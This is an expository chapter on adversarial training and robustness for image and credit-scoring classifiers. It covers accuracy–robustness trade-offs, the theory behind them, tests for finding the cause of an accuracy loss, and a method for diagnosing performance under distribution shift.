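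### How large a change to prepare for

The size of the permitted change has the clearest effect on clean accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at five sizes and tested each model at all five. These are their results under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Largest change in training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
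|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 95.37 | 25.18 | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 94.67 | 85.66 | 73.62 | 44.23 | 7.42 |
| 2/255 | 93.22 | 85.56 | 77.53 | 57.17 | 19.96 |
| 4/255 | 90.91 | 84.95 | 79.14 | 63.09 | 31.49 |
| 8/255 | 86.40 | 80.94 | 75.03 | 60.88 | 37.51 |

Robust training lowers clean accuracy by 0.70 points at 1/255, 2.15 at 2/255, 4.46 at 4/255 and 8.97 at 8/255. From 2/255 upwards, the loss roughly doubles each time the permitted change doubles. Training at 1/255 gives up little clean accuracy and raises accuracy under the weakest attack from 25% to 86%. Preparing for too strong an attack is wasteful, because the 8/255 model does worse than the 4/255 model at every level except 8/255.

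The comparisons within the table are more reliable than the absolute figures. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy in *Robust Alignment* for the same architecture and threat model, compared with 86.40% and 37.51% in the table. They kept the version of each model that did best against PGD during training, while Hou and Liu describe a fixed 200 passes through the data. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because robust accuracy often declines late in training.

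Hou and Liu also ran the test on a news classifier, using an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Training against the strongest version of that attack lowered accuracy on unaltered text only slightly, from 94.2% to 93.1%, but raised accuracy under the attack from 7.9% to only 23.3%.

The permitted change can vary between images. Wang, Ye and colleagues identified images that the model classifies correctly but can misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. Weakening the alterations to those images hardly affected robustness and could raise clean accuracy, but weakening them for the remaining images badly reduced robustness. Their full method also adds a term that encourages consistent predictions. On a WideResNet-28-10, it improved slightly on plain adversarial training, by 0.05 points in clean accuracy and 0.80 points in robust accuracy.

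Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input. Its clean accuracy is 94.56%, against 86.40% for the specialist, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack is 46.63%, against 45.09%. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to 24.47%, 13 points below the specialist's. Its clean accuracy also depends on the operator knowing that no attack is under way. When Hou and Liu left a smaller version permanently on its 8/255 setting, its clean accuracy was 87.44% instead of 93.85%.

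### The trade-off weight and the share of clean examples

Above a certain point, raising the TRADES weight costs clean accuracy without adding robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, with five values of $\beta$:

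| | $\beta$ = 2 | $\beta$ = 3 | $\beta$ = 4 | $\beta$ = 5 | $\beta$ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising the setting from 2 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 2.14 points and also slightly lowers robust accuracy. Earlier researchers found that a value of 5 gave WideResNets the best robust accuracy, so a setting tuned for one architecture can reduce clean accuracy on another without making it more robust.

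Very low TRADES weights give high clean accuracy but little robustness. Hou and Liu trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with weights of 0.2 and 2. At 0.2, clean accuracy was 91.49%, but accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 3.31%. At 2, the figures were 81.92% and 41.50%. A sensible search starts with a low weight and raises it until robust accuracy stops improving.

Builders can also mix unaltered images into the training data. Hou and Liu varied this share from 20% to 50% for their network with the extra input, and measured robust accuracy with PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 73.31% to 76.52% while robust accuracy fell from 21.81% to 21.14%, a tradeoff many builders would accept. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose only 0.72 points and robust accuracy fell 4.56 points. Builders therefore have to test on their own data to find the right share.

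### Extra data and larger networks

More data can improve clean and robust accuracy together. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of the real CIFAR-10 training set and 50 million images from a diffusion model. With real images only, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone gave almost the same results, 94.41% and 73.56%.

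The gain is unusually large because vision transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so a WideResNet would probably gain less. Still, the mixture helps far more than any change to the TRADES weight.

Larger networks and longer training also raise both figures. Wu and colleagues compared their models with the previous best, a WideResNet:

| Model | Passes through the data (epochs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
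|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best WideResNet | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last model took about 16 times as long to train as the base model in the second row, and gained 1.41 points of clean accuracy and 3.66 points of robust accuracy. It trained for five times as many epochs, and the large transformer ran only 3.18 training steps a second, compared with 10.34 for the base one on the same cluster of Google's TPU chips. The last model's clean accuracy is 3.74 points below the 99.50% of the best standard model on record, but almost equal to the 96.00% that a standard WideResNet-28-10 achieved in its original paper.

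### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Few developers can train for 10,000 epochs on a cluster, and many start from a pretrained network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. With standard training, it had 96.26% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Forty epochs of adversarial training took about 4.9 hours on one high-end graphics card and produced 85.04% clean accuracy and 41.16% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

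That is a loss of 11.2 points. The loss was about 22 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 categories. The robust accuracy is also far below the 75% that Wu and colleagues reached with synthetic data and much longer training. Ordinary pretraining gives a high starting accuracy but no robustness to carry over.

The choice of training loss still matters at this stage. TRADES gave 86.24% clean and 41.38% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than with plain adversarial training. Another variant, MART, gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. It reached 44.73% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 75.91%.

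Wang, Ding and Wang also asked how much of the network needs to change. They measured how sensitive the adversarial loss was to each parameter and found that the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total sensitivity. Setting those parameters to zero in the trained robust model cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%.

They then trained only the most affected parameters, 3.6% of the network, and left the others fixed. Robust accuracy was 41.61%, slightly above full training, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower at 82.55%. Under TRADES, the restricted version had higher clean accuracy than full training, 87.00% against 86.24%. The method reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but saved no time, because the program still computes every gradient.

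### Blending a robust and a standard classifier

A builder who already has a robust model and a more accurate standard one can combine them without further training. In *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the combined classifier gives each category $i$ a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\, p^{\text{std}}_i(x) + \alpha\, p^{\text{rob}}_i(x), \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

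The robust model needs at least half the weight because an attacker can make the standard model almost certain of a wrong answer. In the worst case, the standard model puts all its probability on the wrong category. The combined model is then correct only if the robust model's probability for the correct category exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the robust model's weight. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the difference must exceed 0.43.

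Blending works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the blend gives the robust model a weight of $\alpha = 0.7$ and the standard model the remaining 0.3. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, the robust model wrongly gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35, but the standard model gives "cat" 1.00, so the blend favours "cat" by 0.545 to 0.28. On another photograph of a cat, an attacker makes the standard model give "dog" 1.00, but the robust model gives "cat" 0.75 and "dog" 0.15, so the blend still favours "cat" by 0.525 to 0.405.

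Bai and colleagues increase this effect by transforming the robust model's scores with a function whose three parameters are chosen to widen the gap between the model's confident and hesitant answers. They also round the standard model's output so that it assigns 100% probability to its top category. On CIFAR-100, the blend's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best unblended robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. A cruder combination does much worse under attack. In Hou and Liu's tests, a plain ensemble of five networks reached 94.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 20.13% under PGD at 8/255.

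An attack can still make the blend answer wrongly when the robust model is right by only a narrow margin. If the robust model in the attacked example had given "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.30, the blend would have answered "dog", by 0.51 to 0.35. The standard model has almost no robust accuracy, so the blend has little defence against kinds of change the robust model can't handle. It also requires running two networks for every input.

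Testing a blend takes extra care because rounding the standard model's output removes the gradient that many attacks follow. Bai and colleagues wrote attacks that get around this, and anyone who reuses the method should do the same. The rounding probably also makes the blended probabilities poor estimates of risk.

### A test on loan applications

A loan applicant can misstate only some of the facts on a form, whereas an attacker can change any pixel of a photograph. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) applied this limit in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, using about 396,000 loans from the American platform Lending Club. Their attacks could alter only income, debt relative to income, the balance and use of revolving credit, the stated purpose of the loan and the postcode. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on a mix of 80% unaltered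 and 20% attacked applications.

Niewzwaag and colleagues mainly measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen unpaid one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The standard models scored 0.903 to 0.906 on unaltered applications and 0.855 to 0.878 under attack. After adversarial training, the models scored 0.947 to 0.980 against the gradient attacks used in that training. The researchers also report that training on a mixture of attacks preserved performance on unaltered data.

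These results look too good. An applicant can always alter nothing, so a model can't do better under the worst permitted alteration than on honest forms, yet the scores under attack are well above 0.905. The alterations probably reveal which loans are bad. Niewzwaag and colleagues designed the attacks to make bad loans look good, and logistic regression would rank applications almost the same as before if everyone's form had changed in the same way. Its AUC fell, so the alterations must have differed between good and bad borrowers. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise the alteration itself, which would not work where reliable borrowers exaggerate too.

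The size of the alterations is also hard to interpret. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values first, but a tenth of the remaining range may still be more than an applicant could falsely add to their income without being caught.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports a smaller test, in which a PGD attack lowered the AUC of a small credit-default network from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss, and raised the AUC on unaltered inputs to 0.743. Both gains are 0.008, which could easily be chance on a single small network. Neither test gives a bank a usable estimate of how much performance it would give up for robustness.

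### Signs that the protection has failed

The most serious failure is catastrophic overfitting, which mostly affects single-step training. Within a few epochs, accuracy under the training attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, so monitoring it won't reveal the problem. Teymourian and colleagues explain that a fixed step always lands at the same distance from the original image, so the model can learn to classify images correctly at that distance while still misclassifying closer ones. In one of their models trained at 8/255, single-step accuracy was high for changes of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255.

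A method that avoids the problem on one dataset may not avoid it on another. N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise, reached 15.52% accuracy under AutoAttack on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, but only 1.90% on the medical image dataset PathMNIST. It still classified 74.86% of the unaltered PathMNIST images correctly. Teymourian and colleagues' method, which adapts the step size during training, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST under AutoAttack.

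They also offer an early warning that takes almost no extra computation. The program uses gradients that training already computes to compare the direction in which the loss rises fastest before and after the attack step. If the two directions stop aligning, the single step is no longer finding the worst change. In one training run, the alignment began to fall about 50 batches before the gap between single-step and PGD accuracy became visible.

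Other signs appear when the builder tests the finished model:

- **PGD and AutoAttack figures are far apart.** In the tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues on a WideResNet-28-10, MART had the best accuracy of three standard methods under a 10-step PGD attack, at 58.47%, but the worst under AutoAttack, at 50.89%. Plain adversarial training scored 55.81% and 50.96%. A builder who relied on PGD alone would have chosen MART and given up 4.7 points of clean accuracy for no gain in robustness.
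- **Robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy.** This can't happen under a true worst-case attack, so either the attack is weak or the altered inputs reveal their labels, as they probably do in the Lending Club test.
- **The protection disappears under a different kind of change.** Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training against either of two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, protected almost equally well against the other. It helped much less against random corruption that pushed values to their extremes or swapped one category for another. Because the two gradient attacks work in nearly the same way, testing against both adds little, and a builder should include at least one attack of a different kind that played no part in training.

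## Whether the accuracy loss can be avoided

Researchers have proposed three causes for the accuracy gap that Bunzel measured, and whether better methods can close it depends on which is responsible. First, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one may rely on different information in the data. Second, the training set may be too small to teach a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though one exists. Third, the network may be too small to represent such a classifier. More examples could fix the second problem and a larger network the third, but neither would fix the first.

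### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument for a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Its example has two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

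Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Standard training relies on the weak features because the strong one is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature against the label, which turns its mean from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

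No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. Let $\alpha$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered cases where the strong feature is right, and $\beta$ its error rate on those where the strong feature is wrong. Its standard error is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. When the attacker alters a case whose strong feature is right, the strong feature still points to $y$ but the weak ones point to $-y$. The result looks exactly like an unaltered case with label $-y$ and a wrong strong feature. The classifier gives the answer $-y$ to such cases except when it errs, so it classifies the attacked case correctly only with probability $\beta$. By the same reasoning, it classifies an attacked case with a wrong strong feature correctly with probability $\alpha$. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and $p \ge \tfrac12$, then

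$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; p\beta + (1-p)\alpha \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\alpha + (1-p)\beta\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The last row shows a classifier that uses only the strong feature, which scores 95% on both measures against any attacker who changes features by less than 1. Robustness then lowers accuracy by almost five points. The theorem covers every possible classifier, although later papers sometimes describe it as a result about linear ones, and it holds even with unlimited data. It requires an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.015, the classifier that averages the weak features is still right 93% of the time.

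Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the strength of the attack. When they used standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

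People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes to pixels, so one could argue that a classifier that does both must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust machine would lose that advantage.

### Unlimited data can leave the loss in place

The same conflict appears in recent theory on a model closer to current practice. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network used in language models. This model takes labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and classifies a new case without changing its parameters. Each task has two classes that follow normal distributions, with features that may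 differ in strength and noise.

For such data, the most accurate rule weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance, $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The most robust rule uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i + \tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's strength. The extra term reduces the weight of features that are reliable only because they vary so little.

In an invented example with two features, the first has mean 1 and variance 1 for positive cases, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Negative cases have the opposite means. The most accurate weights are 1 and 20. If the attacker can move a case a total distance of 0.203, then $\tau$ is 0.1 and the most robust weights are about 0.91 and 1.82.

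| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate weights | 98.7% | 66.1% |
| Most robust weights | 91.5% | 82.3% |

These figures are for a builder who knows the distributions exactly, so more data could not recover the 7.2 points. If both features had the same variance, the extra term would shrink both weights by the same proportion, so the decisions would not change and robustness would not reduce accuracy.

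Kumano proves that adversarial training brings a sufficiently deep model of this kind to the best possible robust accuracy, given enough tasks and examples. He also proves that the loss of clean accuracy remains even when both are unlimited, except in cases such as the one with equal variances. Experiments with ordinary transformers on real images are consistent with this. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. These experiments used limited data, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss would remain with unlimited data.

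### Real classes may not overlap

In both examples, the two classes overlap, so some cases with different labels look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs of different objects do not overlap in this way. They call classes *r*-separated if examples with different labels are always at least $2r$ apart.

If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It assigns each image to the nearest class. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from the dogs. After a change smaller than $r$, it is less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from the dogs, so the classifier still answers "cat".

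Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Distance here means the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Largest attack the nearest-class rule could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
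| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The distances between test images and training images with different labels were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy and that the data do not make it necessary.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the images in the datasets and not all the images that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect close pairs with different labels to be rare enough not to matter. The example of Tsipras and colleagues suggests that a finite sample can hide the conflict between accuracy and robustness altogether. The accuracy loss in that example is provably unavoidable. But two cases with 10,000 random features almost always differ a great deal in at least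 one of them. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with different labels among 50,000 cases would be about 4 apart, far more than the 0.12 needed for separation.

The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, but someone building a classifier can only compare a new image with the examples in a finite training set. The theorem proves that a good classifier exists, so it doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

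Classes are least likely to be separated when the decisions are about people. If two loan applicants submit identical forms and only one repays, no classifier can be right about both. Some of a bank's accuracy will probably also come from features that applicants could alter.

Yang and colleagues also present evidence that better training can reduce the accuracy loss. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 points for the standard network. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. This raised a TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The best standard model had 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout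 recovered almost half of a loss that some researchers had considered inevitable.

### The definition of robustness can create a loss

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the classifier that follows the stripes has a robust error of 100% only because the usual definition treats the original answer as correct even after the input changes. If the correct answer may change with the input, the same classifier is perfectly accurate and robust.

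Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates three definitions that papers often confuse. They compare the model's answer to the altered input with one of the following:

- the correct answer to the original input, which is how most researchers measure robust accuracy
- the model's own answer to the original input, which measures consistency and can reach 100% for a model that is always wrong
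- the correct answer to the altered input, which is usually unknown

Liu relates the first two in a formula. If $A$ is accuracy and $A^*$ is the share of answers that stay the same after a disturbance, then accuracy on the disturbed inputs is

$$\tilde{A} = A(2A^* - 1) + (1 - A^*).$$

With $A = 0.90$ and $A^* = 0.95$, $\tilde{A}$ is 0.86. By this formula, raising accuracy lowers $\tilde{A}$ only if the model changes more than half of its answers. However, the formula assumes that the model is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and that a wrong answer becomes right when it changes. Those assumptions can hold when the noise is random and there are only two categories, but not when an attacker alters only the cases the model gets right.

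The choice of definition matters for ordinary benchmarks too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on altered CIFAR-10 images and found that the participants' performance was far from perfect. Some permitted changes produced images that no longer fitted their original labels, so a model marked wrong on such an image has not necessarily made a mistake.

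### Too few examples

An accurate and robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* with an example in which the classes don't overlap. Each case has several strong features, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to every possible combination of their values. Each case also has a tiny feature whose sign always equals the label.

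A standard classifier can reach 100% accuracy by reading the tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule that assigns a label to each list of strong features. For a million training cases, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 26 strong features, which gives about 67 million possible lists. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them, and since the rule is arbitrary, the learner can only guess the labels of the rest. On average, no learning method exceeds 51% robust accuracy, although a classifier that used the rule would score 100%.

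Real categories are far more regular than an arbitrary rule, so this example is a worst case, but milder versions exist. Prach and Lampert describe a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, who found a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Kumano proves a similar gap for the labelled examples that his transformers are given. To come equally close to their respective optima, the standard model needs one example and the robust model needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

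To test the effect on real images, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They kept total computation constant by training longer on smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy, the share of images with mathematically guaranteed robustness, by about five points. Extra computation alone helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

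They also looked for useful but faint information, like the tiny feature in their example. They split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each, and removed the 512 with the most variation. The remaining components contained only about 2% of the total variation, yet a standard network trained on them reached about 85% accuracy. When they combined these faint components with the 16 that had the most variation, a standard network reached 86% accuracy, while a robust network reached only 35% robust accuracy.

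These results fit either explanation. The faint components could be a shortcut that a robust model learns to do without once it has enough examples, or they could carry information found nowhere else in the image. For CIFAR-10, the 17-point rise in clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues obtained from synthetic images favours the first explanation.

Adding more data may not be practical, however. Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs to fit formulas that predict how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. They estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 by scaling up current methods would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer.

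### Too small a model

A robust boundary between categories can be more complicated than an accurate one, and a small network may be unable to represent it. In Yang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the smaller network trained with a high TRADES weight had 97.50% clean accuracy on the training images and 97.54% on the test images, so it had not overfitted. Standard training of the same network gave 99.20% on the test images. The larger network lost no accuracy, with 99.59% under TRADES and 99.51% under standard training.

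The *law of robustness* is a general result of this kind. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. A low constant means that small changes to the input have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples more closely than the noise in their labels allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

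$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input features.

A counting argument explains the formula. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, meaning that the data are spread out so that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that one such function matches the random errors in $n$ labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ different functions. For one of them to match, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

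CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and lowering it to about 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula omits constants and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

Work published in 2026 extends the law:

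- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes a restriction on the size of the weights for a common family of two-layer networks. Up to a logarithmic factor, he proves that a network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{n/m}$, so a smooth fit takes roughly one neuron per example. Networks with three layers and unrestricted weights can break the law.
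- von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a version for classifiers, whose answers jump from one category to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They measure stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. A classifier that fits noisy data with about as many parameters as examples must be unstable, and high stability requires about $nd$ parameters.
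- More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study what the law implies for new cases. They prove that a smooth model that fits noisy labels too closely must have a higher robust loss on new data than on its training data.

More and colleagues also use a version of the law that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. Its lower bound grows as $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound is nearly uninformative for images. The stronger version of the law therefore depends on assuming isoperimetry, and nobody knows how well real images satisfy that assumption.

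The law gives a necessary network size, but a network of that size may not be robust or accurate. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found that stability rose and then levelled off. Their fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so the experiment is weak evidence about good image classifiers.

Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that network size is not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. They trained networks that fitted the whole training set with guaranteed robustness but did much worse on test images. One of their architectures reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, but not both at once.

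In theory, if the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited, robustness can move the boundary between two categories only a limited distance. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that for an attack of size $\epsilon$, the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one is at most proportional to $\epsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. They assume that one label becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

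This supports the view, which Morris and colleagues credit to Nakkiran, that some reported trade-offs arise because the permitted classifiers are too simple. Robustness can still be hard to achieve in practice, because the factor in front of $\epsilon$ can grow in proportion to the number of features, and the number of examples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For an attack of size 0.1 and ten features, the guarantee requires between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples.

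### Tests for finding the cause

A builder who has measured a loss of clean accuracy can narrow down the cause with a few experiments, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Ask people to label altered inputs without seeing the originals.** If they often disagree with the original label, the threat model is too wide. The builder should reduce the permitted change before spending anything on data or computation. For a loan form, the equivalent question is whether an applicant who really had the altered facts would be just as likely to repay.

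2. **Check the robust model on its own training data.** If it does poorly there, both with and without attacks, the network is probably too small or the training too short. The builder should train a larger network for longer and see whether the loss shrinks, as it did with the handwritten digits. If the model does well on the training data but poorly on new cases, it has too few examples or needs a method such as dropout. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified about 93% of training images correctly under attack and 44% of test images, which points clearly to limited data.

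3. **Train standard and robust models on a quarter, half and all of the data, and compare their clean accuracy at each size.** A gap that keeps shrinking suggests that more data will help. One that stays constant or widens suggests a conflict. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful. The builder should repeat the largest run with a bigger network, because a network that is too small also produces a constant gap.

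4. **Train a standard model on only the information an attacker could erase.** For images, this can be the faint components that Prach and Lampert isolated, and for loans, the facts that applicants could misstate. High accuracy shows that a standard model has fragile information to draw on. The builder should then train another standard model on the remaining information alone. If it matches the full model, robustness need not cost much. If it falls short even with plenty of data and a large network, the shortfall is a rough estimate of the loss that will remain.

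The last test is more reliable for tabular data than for images. A bank can list which facts it has verified. In a photograph, however, a fragile feature may depend on many pixels at once, and removing faint components does not remove every such feature.

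## Preparing for deployment data that differ from the training data

Distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy even when nobody is trying to fool it. Builders should identify the kind of shift they expect before choosing a robust method, because a method that protects against one kind can be useless against another.

Researchers write $X$ for the facts about a case and $Y$ for its outcome. In an X-shift, also called covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the outcomes for each kind of case stay as likely as before. For example, a bank might get more self-employed applicants, who repay as often as they did before. In a Y|X-shift, or concept shift, the same facts lead to a different outcome, as when applicants with identical forms start defaulting more often after a factory closes. Label shift is a change in the overall share of each outcome, such as the default rate, and either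 an X-shift or a Y|X-shift can cause it.

After an X-shift, the right prediction for each form stays the same, so one model can in principle do well both before and after. The risk is that it does badly on kinds of applicants that were rare in the training data. After a Y|X-shift, the right prediction for some forms has changed, so a model that fits the new population must do worse on the old one, however it is trained.

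### Finding out what changed

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, presents a method for splitting a loss of accuracy into parts. The method compares the training and deployment populations only on the kinds of case found in both, because we cannot learn how self-employed applicants, for example, would have behaved from a dataset that contains none.

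1. Train a classifier to tell training cases from new cases. For each case $x$ it gives a probability $\pi(x)$ that the case is new.
2. Reweight both datasets so that they represent the same shared population. With samples of equal size, each training case gets weight $\pi(x)$ and each new case gets $1-\pi(x)$. Cases that the classifier can confidently assign to one side count for little.
3. Compute the model's error rate on the training population, on the shared population with the old outcomes, on the shared population with the new outcomes, and on the new population.

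Suppose the bank's training data contain 80% salaried and 20% self-employed applicants, with error rates of 5% and 15%, respectively. A year later, 40% of applicants are salaried, 40% are self-employed and 20% do gig work, which no one in the training data did. The error rates are now 10%, 20% and 30%. The shared population is two thirds salaried and one third self-employed.

| Population and outcomes | Error rate | Increase | Cause of the increase |
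|---|---|---|---|
| Training population, old outcomes | 7.0% | | |
| Shared population, old outcomes | 8.3% | 1.3 points | More of the familiar cases that were always harder |
| Shared population, new outcomes | 13.3% | 5.0 points | A changed link between form and repayment |
| New population, new outcomes | 18.0% | 4.7 points | A kind of applicant missing from the training data |

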